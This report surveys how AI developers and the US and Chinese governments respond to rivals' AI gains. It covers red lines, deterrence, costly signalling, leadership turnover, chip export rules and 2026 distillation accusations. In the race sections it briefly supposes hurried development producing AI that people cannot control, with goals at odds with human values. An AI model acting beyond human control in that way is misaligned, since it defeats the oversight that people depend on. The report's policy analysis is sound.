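# How AI developers and governments respond to rivals' capability gains: tolerance, red lines and signals

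## What counts as a capability gain, a red line and a signal

AI developers, and the governments that sponsor or regulate them, follow their rivals' progress closely and respond to it unevenly. When a competitor releases a better general-purpose model, developers usually respond by releasing another model. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, Google released the first of three Gemini 4 models on the 10th, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). When Google presented the last of its three models, Gemini 4 Neon, it compared the model's test scores with those of named Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to Republic World's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Neon AI Model*.

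Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, was received differently. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged that Moonshot had built it by distilling Anthropic's Claude, which means training it on Claude's outputs. Developers dispute the use of distillation without the model owner's permission. The Next Web's *China accuses the US of ‘AI hegemonism’ and threatens countermeasures* describes how the allegation grew into a quarrel over sanctions and chips. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* and said distillation was common in both countries.

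The contrast suggests that actors object less to a rival's gain than to how the rival made it, but the two cases also differ in who the rival was. Asia Times reported that Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, had trained its model Inkling using data generated by an earlier Kimi model. Critics regard this as the same practice that Washington was threatening to punish. An objection to the method may therefore also be an objection to a Chinese company catching up.

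A capability gain is an increase in what an actor's AI systems can do, whether the actor releases them or keeps them in-house. Public releases are an imperfect guide to these gains. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, but it is available only to organisations that pass a verification programme or use it through an Anthropic security product. Tolerance means knowing of a rival's gain and taking no step to prevent, reverse or punish it. A competing release, even if aggressively marketed, counts as tolerance because it leaves the rival's gain intact.

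### The actors and how they face one another

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In the United States they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which makes Grok. Their main Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. The US government acts through the White House, the Commerce Department and the security agencies, and the Chinese government mainly through its commerce ministry and its industry and internet regulators.

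Developers respond to rival developers mostly by competing with them and sometimes by complaining publicly. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, as Fortune (2026) reported. A company in that position can close accounts, go to court or ask its government for help, but it cannot impose sanctions.

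Governments can, and they can direct them at a foreign developer or the state behind it. In September 2026 an American advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), named six Chinese developers and judged that they had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". Dealings between the two governments mix pressure with agreement. Days before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen that November, Washington tightened its curbs on chip exports and Beijing threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. At the meeting the two leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi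 agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Rivals often see little difference between a company and its state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure its adversaries, cites research on Chinese military writing about AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that achieved superhuman play at the board game Go. The Chinese researchers treated the company's achievement as a measure of American state power. A developer that announces a breakthrough to its customers may therefore also send an unintended signal to a foreign defence ministry.

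### The parts of a red line

A red line is a limit that an actor sets by stating or implying that crossing it will bring a specific response. It has four parts: a forbidden act, a way to detect it, a promised response, and a party that is supposed to hold back.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds conditions that a red line must meet to deter a rival. The rival must be unable to reach the unwanted outcome without crossing the line, and whoever draws the line must be able to communicate it clearly and monitor it. The rival must also weigh harms against benefits, believe that the other side has the means and the will to respond, and expect the response to do it more harm than crossing the line would do it good. The first condition matters because the line is rarely the feared outcome itself. A government that fears an AI-designed weapon might forbid training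 any model able to design one, to leave itself time to respond. If a rival could get the weapon without training such a model, the line would be in the wrong place.

China's commerce ministry gave a real but incomplete example on 9 September 2026. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes its spokesperson as promising "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acts to suppress Chinese AI companies on the pretext of fighting distillation. It is clear whom the warning addresses and broadly clear what act would trigger it. Published sanctions would be easy to detect, though the two governments could argue over whether a given measure amounted to suppression. The response is the weakest part because the ministry named no particular countermeasure, which preserved its freedom of action and left Washington to guess what it would do.

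An implicit red line is unstated, so the other side must infer it from conduct, capabilities or hints. MIRI gives Taiwan as an example. The United States is deliberately ambiguous about whether it would fight for the island, but the start of a large-scale Chinese attack is widely understood as the point at which it might. Ambiguity avoids a public promise that would be damaging to keep or to break, but it also makes the rival more likely to misjudge where the line is.

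Public debate also uses "red line" for a limit that developers impose on themselves, called a capability threshold. This is a level of ability at which a developer's policy calls for added safeguards or a halt. The policy, known as a safety framework, is published and states which safeguards go with which thresholds. The developer tests its own model and restrains itself if the model reaches the threshold, without threatening a rival. The same ability can still be both a developer's threshold and a red line between rivals. MIRI notes that *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, counts expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research among its critical capabilities. A developer might treat autonomous research as the point at which to lock down its own systems, while a foreign government might treat it as grounds for attacking those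 systems.

### Deterrence and reassurance

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening consequences that outweigh its expected gain. It succeeds when the party making the threat never has to carry it out. MIRI divides deterrence into the usual two forms. Deterrence by denial persuades the rival that the act itself will fail, as when a country arms an ally so that an invasion looks hopeless. Deterrence by punishment persuades the rival that even a successful act would leave it worse off, for instance because sanctions would follow. Both differ from preventive action, which uses sabotage or force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

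*Superintelligence Strategy* combines the two in what it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), where states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. The proposal responds to the fear that one state might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. Whether AI could confer such a lead is disputed, but Patell and Guest point out that a rival's belief that it could may be enough to start a conflict.

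That is also their argument for reassurance, which means trying to persuade a rival that it will not be harmed if it holds back. Threats depend on reassurance too, because a government that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason to stay behind the line. Developers face a similar commercial problem, since a company that slows down alone may lose customers. One remedy is a conditional commitment, a promise that depends on what rivals do. A developer might promise pacing (deliberately developing more slowly than it could, but not stopping) for as long as its competitors did the same.

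### Cheap talk and costly signals

All of these strategies rely on signals. A signal is a statement or act meant to change what a rival believes about one's intentions or abilities. The simplest is cheap talk, a message the sender can send without giving anything up. A government that plans to exploit its lead can give the same private assurance as one that plans to share it, so the assurance does little to distinguish them. Cheap talk can still convey some information. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in a game between a sender and a receiver that such messages can be more precise when the two sides' interests align more closely. For example, rivals can tell each other more when both want to avoid an accident than when each wants to win. Trager's *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* describes Crawford and Sobel's result as the foundation of later work on diplomatic communication.

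Where interests conflict, the sender needs a costly signal, one that an insincere actor would be less willing to send because sending it or going back on it is costly. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds in relations between states, tying hands and sinking costs. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, credits the idea of tying hands to the economist Thomas Schelling in the 1950s. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a paper published in 2021, noticed that Fearon's two kinds differ both in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on the sender keeping its word. Combining these two distinctions gives four kinds of signal.

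| | Same cost whatever the sender does next | Cost depends on whether the sender keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| **Borne now** | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| **Borne later** | Installment costs | Tying hands |

A sender that ties its hands faces a penalty only if it breaks its word. For example, a president who publicly vows to defend an ally would anger voters by backing down. Patell and Guest adapt the idea to reassurance by attaching the penalty to a broken promise of restraint. Sunk costs are those the sender cannot recover once it incurs them. Burning money is the pure case. Troop mobilisation is the textbook example, but it is not a pure one, because mobilised troops also improve the odds of winning.

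Installment costs are future costs that the sender will bear whatever happens, such as the upkeep of a military base in a country it has promised to protect. Quek estimates the upkeep of one NATO nuclear base at about 260 million dollars a year. Reducible costs are ones that the sender pays in advance and partly recovers by following through. For example, a government that builds bomb shelters pays for them now, but the shelters would lower its losses if it went to war.

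Quek tested all four on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory, and that the threat had cost X nothing, a little or a great deal (0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale). Participants judged how likely X was to carry out the threat. High costs made every kind of signal more credible. Low costs made a signal more credible only when they were reducible. The countries were imaginary and the signals were threats of war, so the result is at best suggestive for promises about AI.

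Real decision-makers seem to read costly signals roughly as the theory assumes. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, put similar scenarios to members of the Israeli parliament and found that both tied hands and sunk costs shaped their assessments of resolve. But people may believe a signal without yielding to it. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, found in experiments that participants he had assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, but the recipients did not give way as the senders expected.

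### Telling whether a signal worked

A signal's effect is even harder to identify outside the laboratory because, as Quek notes, signals almost always arrive together with other information. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote a letter on 26 October proposing a peaceful settlement. Shortly before, his intelligence services had reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties, that American forces had gone on higher alert, and that a journalist had let slip that an intervention in Cuba was close. An American naval blockade was also in force. We can't tell from the letter's timing alone which of these led him to write it, or whether any one would have been enough.

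An apparent response to a rival has sometimes been planned already. Riley (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters*, covered two launches on the same day, 22 September 2026. OpenAI launched second, as "counters" suggests, but it cannot have trained its two new models that day. At most it could have adjusted the date or the price. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models*, reported the same launches with a wry reminder that the industry was supposed to be slowing down. Two rivals may also move together because both are reacting to something else, such as a new generation of chips or a security scare.

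Counting the visible successes and failures of signals introduces a further bias. A rival that quietly respects an implicit red line never provokes a warning, so the public record overrepresents rivals that were determined to go ahead. A lack of visible change also does not prove that a signal failed, because the rival may have dropped a plan that outsiders never knew about.

Anyone who claims that a signal worked therefore has to show that the rival changed the behaviour the signal named, and that it would not have done so without the signal.

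The dispute over distillation may have prompted Chinese developers to seek guidance from their regulator, but the available evidence doesn't show which American action did so. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries a Reuters investigation from November 2026, reports that American officials raised the practice with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to one unnamed person, Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection of their output begins. These requests don't show that collection changed, since a company can ask for guidance and go on collecting. The same person attributed them to concern about growing geopolitical sensitivity, which makes the dispute as a whole a plausible cause. But that doesn't separate the effect of the July talks from that of the sanctions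 threat the same month or the public advisory in September. Separating them would require something like dated internal plans from before the talks, or a comparable group of developers whom no one had warned.

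## The case for accepting rivals' gains and competing

The simplest response to a rival's capability gain is to accept it and try to do better. Supporters argue that leads in AI are short, so stopping any one gain achieves little, while trying to stop it takes resources and invites retaliation. They add that competition gives more people access to better and cheaper models and makes it harder for one company to dominate. They also argue that anyone who slows down alone lets someone else take the lead.

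People who take the dangers of AI seriously also make this last argument. Anthropic is among the companies that fear losing control of systems that can improve themselves, but its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, told a forum in September 2026 that the United States had to stay ahead. "You cannot do safety from second place," she said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington*.

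### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from more than 50 tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top place for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The top place changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. The median time at the top was about seven weeks.

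These figures suggest that a developer would gain little by stopping a single rival model. A separate analysis by Epoch AI found that the highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so seven weeks of progress is worth about two points. By comparison, about eight points separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months later. If the leading company had blocked the model that overtook it, it would typically have stayed ahead for only about seven more weeks, until the next one arrived. Most lawsuits take longer than that, and a trade dispute could easily cost more than such a lead is worth.

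The count exaggerates the turnover between companies because it tracks models. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before OpenAI's own o1 replaced it and led for another 98, so the company stayed on top for 194 days in a row. Globaia, a campaign site that uses Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between developers since GPT-4. Epoch also treats any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* notes that the jumps from one leader to the next have become smaller, so short stays at the top reflect more frequent small steps as well as fiercer competition.

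Gains also spread beyond the companies that make them. Every model to reach the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, but Chinese models have trailed by only seven months on average, and by between four and 14 months overall, according to Epoch AI. In another comparison, Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been about four months behind the best closed ones. Supporters of competition can reasonably call this a benefit, since an ability that one company sells today is likely to be available from several suppliers within a year. The spread also makes it harder for any company to turn a lead into lasting control.

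Leads may not stay short. The Los Angeles Times reported that some researchers and industry experts believe the first company to master recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, could pull too far ahead for anyone to catch up. If they are right, a rival's next gain could matter far more than the 17 changes of leader since GPT-4, and the short leads so far would be a poor guide to whether to accept it.

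### How developers answer a rival's release

Rivals can release competing models within days or weeks of each other. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days later, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Epoch AI scored GPT-5.2 at 153.75 and Gemini 3 Pro at 153.43, effectively a tie. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models on the same day.

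Quick responses like OpenAI's same-day launch in September 2026 must draw on work already under way. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, estimates that major releases are usually two to six weeks apart and says developers hold back stronger models for internal research. The estimate is loose, but if developers do hold models back, a rival's release may affect when they make a gain public more than when they achieve it.

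Developers also compete on price. Campbell described the Anthropic and OpenAI models of 22 September 2026 as both cheaper and more powerful. A price cut, like a competing release, is a form of tolerance, even when it takes customers from a rival. Developers have few alternatives when a rival has built its model independently, because measures against distillation do not help in that case.

### What Washington lets pass

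Governments have stronger tools, so their restraint is more revealing. In January 2025 DeepSeek alarmed the American technology industry with a capable low-cost model. Later that year a committee of officials from departments including Commerce, Defense and State approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List. American companies need a licence to supply anyone on this list, and the government usually refuses.

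In June 2026 the Commerce Department had still not published the listing. Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, reports that more than 100 other companies were also waiting. Two unnamed people said the administration had delayed to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had reportedly tried to avoid listing Chinese companies since late 2025. Washington had reason to worry about retaliation because China dominates the supply of rare earth minerals that American defence, car and chip companies need.

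Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence*, linked the delay to President Trump's meeting with President Xi. The meeting may have been one reason but was probably not the only one, because the delay began months before Trump's visit to Beijing that spring and continued after it.

Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, criticized the reported US delay in blacklisting DeepSeek, telling Reuters that trade policy was overshadowing a critical national security tool. Chinese experts cited in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) welcomed the delay as a positive signal for US-China relations, while China's foreign ministry repeated its opposition to the blacklist itself.

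The US government has acted against other Chinese gains, and eventually took narrower action against DeepSeek. In March 2025 it put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on the Entity List, alleging that the academy was developing AI models and chips for military use, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*. On 19 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek from their computer systems, and the State Department sanctioned Shanghai Zhisuan Technology and four related entities over alleged theft of AI trade secrets. The sanctions were based on a jury verdict that a court had partly overturned. China's commerce ministry protested against both actions and promised to "take all necessary measures", according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus*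 (2026).

On 23 November, the Commerce Department added seven companies to the Entity List, the first additions since October 2025. They include an Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for diverting chips to China. DeepSeek was not added. The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* describes the pressure from lawmakers and officials that preceded the move. The department cited a risk that the seven companies would divert advanced chips, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. Alibaba denied that its subsidiary had ever done so.

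| Gain or activity | Who made it | Response | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better general-purpose models | American developers | Accepted: rivals launched their own | Usually none |
| Low-cost model, January 2025 | DeepSeek | Accepted: the US government approved a blacklisting but held it back | Avoiding tension with Beijing, according to unnamed sources |
| Use in federal computer systems | DeepSeek | Resisted: removal order | Sensitive data could reach China |
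| AI for military use | Beijing Academy of AI | Resisted: Entity List | Threat to national security |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Moonshot | Resisted: threat of sanctions | Alleged distillation of Claude |
| Alleged use of stolen secrets | Shanghai Zhisuan | Resisted: sanctions | Trade secret theft |
| Access to chips through Southeast Asia | Megaspeed and an Alibaba subsidiary | Resisted: Entity List | Risk of diversion to unauthorised users |

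In these cases, American officials objected to military use, to how a company obtained its gain, or to the risk of using its product. None said they objected simply because a Chinese model had improved. But they may not have given all their reasons, and an official who wants to slow a competitor has good reason to talk about theft.

Washington held back on DeepSeek even though officials had reviewed the company and approved its listing, and a senior State Department official had accused it of supporting China's military and intelligence services. Indifference therefore cannot explain the restraint, and those officials can hardly have judged DeepSeek's progress harmless.

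The US government's inability to stop DeepSeek's models from spreading explains more of its decision not to list the company. Adding DeepSeek to the Entity List could cut it off from American technology, but DeepSeek releases its models openly, and a listing cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Even so, the Commerce Department could have published the listing, as it did for the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and chose not to.

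Trade interests are the explanation that best fits the delay. The delay also protected Chinese companies that officials had linked to Russian drones or to sales of restricted Nvidia chips, so it probably did not reflect a special judgement about AI. The main weakness of this explanation is that it relies on unnamed sources, and the Commerce Department did not directly answer questions about the delay.

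American developers accept one another's gains for reasons other than trade, probably because they have little power to stop an independent rival and can expect to catch up soon. Washington may have found it easier to leave DeepSeek alone because it was similarly confident. American models have led throughout the period, so Washington's restraint is weak evidence of how it would react to a Chinese model that took first place.

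### Why neither government has agreed to slow down

Refusing to restrain one's own developers is different from tolerating a rival's progress, but the two often go together. In September 2026 Trump repeatedly rejected calls to slow AI development, arguing that regulation would cede ground to China. He called the growing concern about AI's dangers a "hoax" and wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", the Los Angeles Times reported. Over the summer, though, his administration had come to support some oversight, in the form of a loose federal framework for releasing the most advanced systems.

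Beijing did not offer to slow down either. When a researcher's warning set off a US debate about AI safety that month, a foreign ministry spokesperson said more about American conduct than about the pace of development, accusing Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". In October, China's commerce ministry defended its companies' rapid development as the product of long-term investment and self-reliance, according to The Korea Times.

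Chinese leaders appear worried about losing control of AI. Xi raised the risk in a speech in July, and in September the country's spy chief warned that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party rule. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that China seemed more willing to discuss an agreement as it fell behind. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, doubted that this worry would lead Beijing to seek a negotiated solution, particularly when it was at a disadvantage.

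### Whether racing defeats itself

Some supporters of competition want to do more than match their rivals. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe a view they call AGI Racing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field. A state that races tries above all to develop AGI first, so it has a reason to avoid restricting its own developers and to slow down other countries' developers. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, expressed both aims in August 2026 when he called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

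Racing is hard to reconcile with tolerating rivals' gains. Supporters of racing think the first state to control AGI could gain a decisive strategic advantage. If they are right, a state cannot safely accept a rival's decisive gain. If leads remain short, tolerance is much safer, but a state also gains less by racing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the logic of racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each have reason to make a choice that leaves both worse off. The first number in each cell is State A's payoff and the second is State B's.

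| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that these payoffs leave out much of the danger. A hurried developer is more likely to build an AI that people cannot control and whose goals conflict with human values. A state that expects its rival to win might also start a preventive war. These dangers would threaten the winner too. If they lowered the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to −1, A would do better to hold back and accept 0, even if it knew that B would race.

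They also argue that a state can influence whether its rival races. Suppose that B will certainly race if A does, so A's expected payoff from racing is 2. If A holds back and B then races with probability *q*, A's expected payoff is 3(1 − *q*), which is more than 2 whenever *q* is below one third. The exact threshold means little, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say only the order of the payoffs matters. But the example shows that the disagreement is partly about how likely a rival is to return restraint.

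In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply the argument to the United States and China. A country that races may lose, provoke a war, or help create an AI that no country controls. They think war becomes more likely partly because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides could overestimate their chances. They also judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. If the United States races, it could therefore prompt China to do the same.

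Supporters of racing can answer that slowing down may also delay safety research, because researchers need advanced models to study and may need to use them as research tools. More often, they reply that slowing down alone only changes who leads. The distillation and theft that American officials allege suggest that China wants similar capabilities, whatever it says about the race. This makes it riskier to count on Chinese restraint, though it does not show that China would try to overtake the United States if American developers slowed down.

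The reply is stronger for a company than for a country. A developer that paused for seven weeks could easily lose first place to an American competitor. In the period Epoch AI measured, the United States led China by an average of seven months and never by less than four. If all American developers paused for a few weeks, the country would probably stay ahead, provided the gap had not narrowed. If they paused for longer, it could lose the lead unless China slowed down too.

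## The case for blocking the means by which rivals gain

A government that will not slow its own developers can still protect their lead by withholding what rivals need. Supporters of this approach accept that a rival may catch up through its own work, but object when it does so with American chips, the outputs of American models or stolen research.

The argument is partly about fairness, since a company that paid to develop a model should not have to help a competitor copy it. It is also practical, because refusing to sell something is cheaper and less dangerous than sabotaging a rival's research. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) adds that models trained on Claude's outputs without permission are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, so dangerous abilities could spread without them.

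The fairness argument applies poorly to chip sales. A Chinese company that buys an American chip pays for it, and officials who block such sales object to what the buyer could do with the chip.

### Chips

Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia is the leading supplier. The United States began controlling sales of advanced AI chips in 2022 to limit China's access to processors that could support advanced AI and military uses, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Exporters must apply for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, and how BIS treats an application depends largely on the chip's performance.

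In January 2026, BIS (2026) stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to sell certain chips to China. It now considers each application on its merits if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, as Nvidia's H200 does. TPP combines the number of operations a chip can perform each second with their numerical precision, and memory bandwidth is how fast the chip can move data in and out of its memory.

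President Trump announced the change on 8 December 2025, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra (2026). Sellers must show that the exports will not reduce the supply available to American customers, and shipments to China cannot exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States. Buyers must screen their own customers, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips. Chips that enter the United States on their way to China incur a 25% tariff. BIS still presumes that it will refuse applications to send the same chips to China from a third country, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

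BIS justified the looser policy by the need to maintain American "technological superiority". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. Supporters of tighter controls want the same superiority but expect chip sales to erode it. The two sides disagree partly about whether the United States gains more from China's dependence on its chips or from China's shortage of them.

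Few of the licensed chips seem to have reached mainland China. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and Jeffrey Kessler pressed BIS staff to speed up approvals, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But Beijing restricted imports to encourage companies to use domestic chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the first deliveries that August and said that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Financial Express reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November for permission to enter the mainland.

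Nvidia sold 2.4 billion dollars' worth of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. In late 2026, American policy allowed licensed H200 sales, but Beijing's import limits and Nvidia's own decision held them back.

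Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them by renting computing power from data centres abroad. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 reversed this position, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

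Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The same limit applies to companies headquartered in Macau or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H200s, and VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. These figures imply roughly 16,000 TPP per H200 and 36,000 for each of the more advanced chips, so the more advanced chips are well above the January limit.

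The rule also requires a data centre that already owns the chips to get a licence before it starts renting that much capacity to a Chinese company, and the data centre cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between linked sites, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators already providing such access have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a higher risk of diversion, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the transaction.

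Remote access matters most for pretraining, the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That forecast is for a complete cutoff, but BIS will consider licences case by case. Developers that rely less on overseas data centres may lose less. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), said that Zhipu and DeepSeek were working with Huawei to train on its chips, though China still struggled to make enough of them.

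China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and breaking understandings between the two countries. Rush Doshi, a former White House official, attributed the rule to the controversy around Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days earlier. If he is right, a new Chinese model was not the immediate reason for the rule.

### Distillation

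To distil a rival's model, a company sends it large numbers of prompts and trains its own model on the answers. It can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's answers, then use the grades as rewards in training. The most valuable data are records of the reasoning the stronger model writes out before it answers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

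Distillation mainly helps with post-training, which refines a model after pretraining. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation would therefore affect Chinese companies sooner than limits on computing power would, but mostly by slowing updates between flagship models. Anthropic argues that the two measures reinforce each other because large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips.

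Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic objects to competitors distilling its models without permission, in breach of its terms of service and its ban on commercial access from China. The main accusations in 2026 with published figures were as follows.

| Date | Accuser | Accused | Alleged scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | Anthropic | MiniMax | More than 13 million exchanges |
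| 23 February | Anthropic | Moonshot | More than 3.4 million exchanges |
| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek | More than 150,000 exchanges |
| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June |
| 8 September | NSA, CISA and FBI | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI | Billions of tokens (short pieces of text) since late 2024 |
| 10 September | Anthropic | Alibaba | More than 151 million exchanges from May to July |
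| 10 September | Anthropic | DeepSeek | More than 12 million exchanges in 14 days in July |

In February Anthropic said it had identified the companies behind the fraudulent accounts with high confidence, using network addresses, technical records and, in some cases, observations by other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched records from Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training, and said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. This evidence about who was behind the accounts is fairly detailed, but it comes from Anthropic's own records, and outsiders cannot check it from the published summary.

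The same month, OpenAI wrote to members of the House China Select Committee that it had seen evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" from OpenAI and other American developers, according to Defense One (2026). OpenAI worded this more cautiously than Anthropic did, since evidence of an attempt doesn't show that it succeeded.

The White House took up the complaint on 23 April. In a memo to government departments, Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns, Michigan Public (2026) reported. He named no companies but promised to share information with American developers, help them build defences and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The next day the State Department reportedly sent a formal message to Beijing and told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek,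 Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba in a June letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, sent before a hearing on AI. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports the larger figures that Anthropic published in September. Anthropic said it treated the activity as one coordinated campaign because the accounts had shared a single fixed prompt. The two Alibaba counts cover overlapping periods, so their totals cannot be added.

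The September advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI went further than the companies had. The agencies said that distillation was the core of the six developers' strategy, and that Moonshot had used Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3 and GPT-4o data to train the earlier Kimi K2. They also called DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

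In the advisory, the agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but they date R1's release to early 2025, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August of that year. At most, GPT-5 could have helped with later versions. The error, if it is one, doesn't refute the wider accusation, but it is a reason not to treat the list as a precise record of what went into each model.

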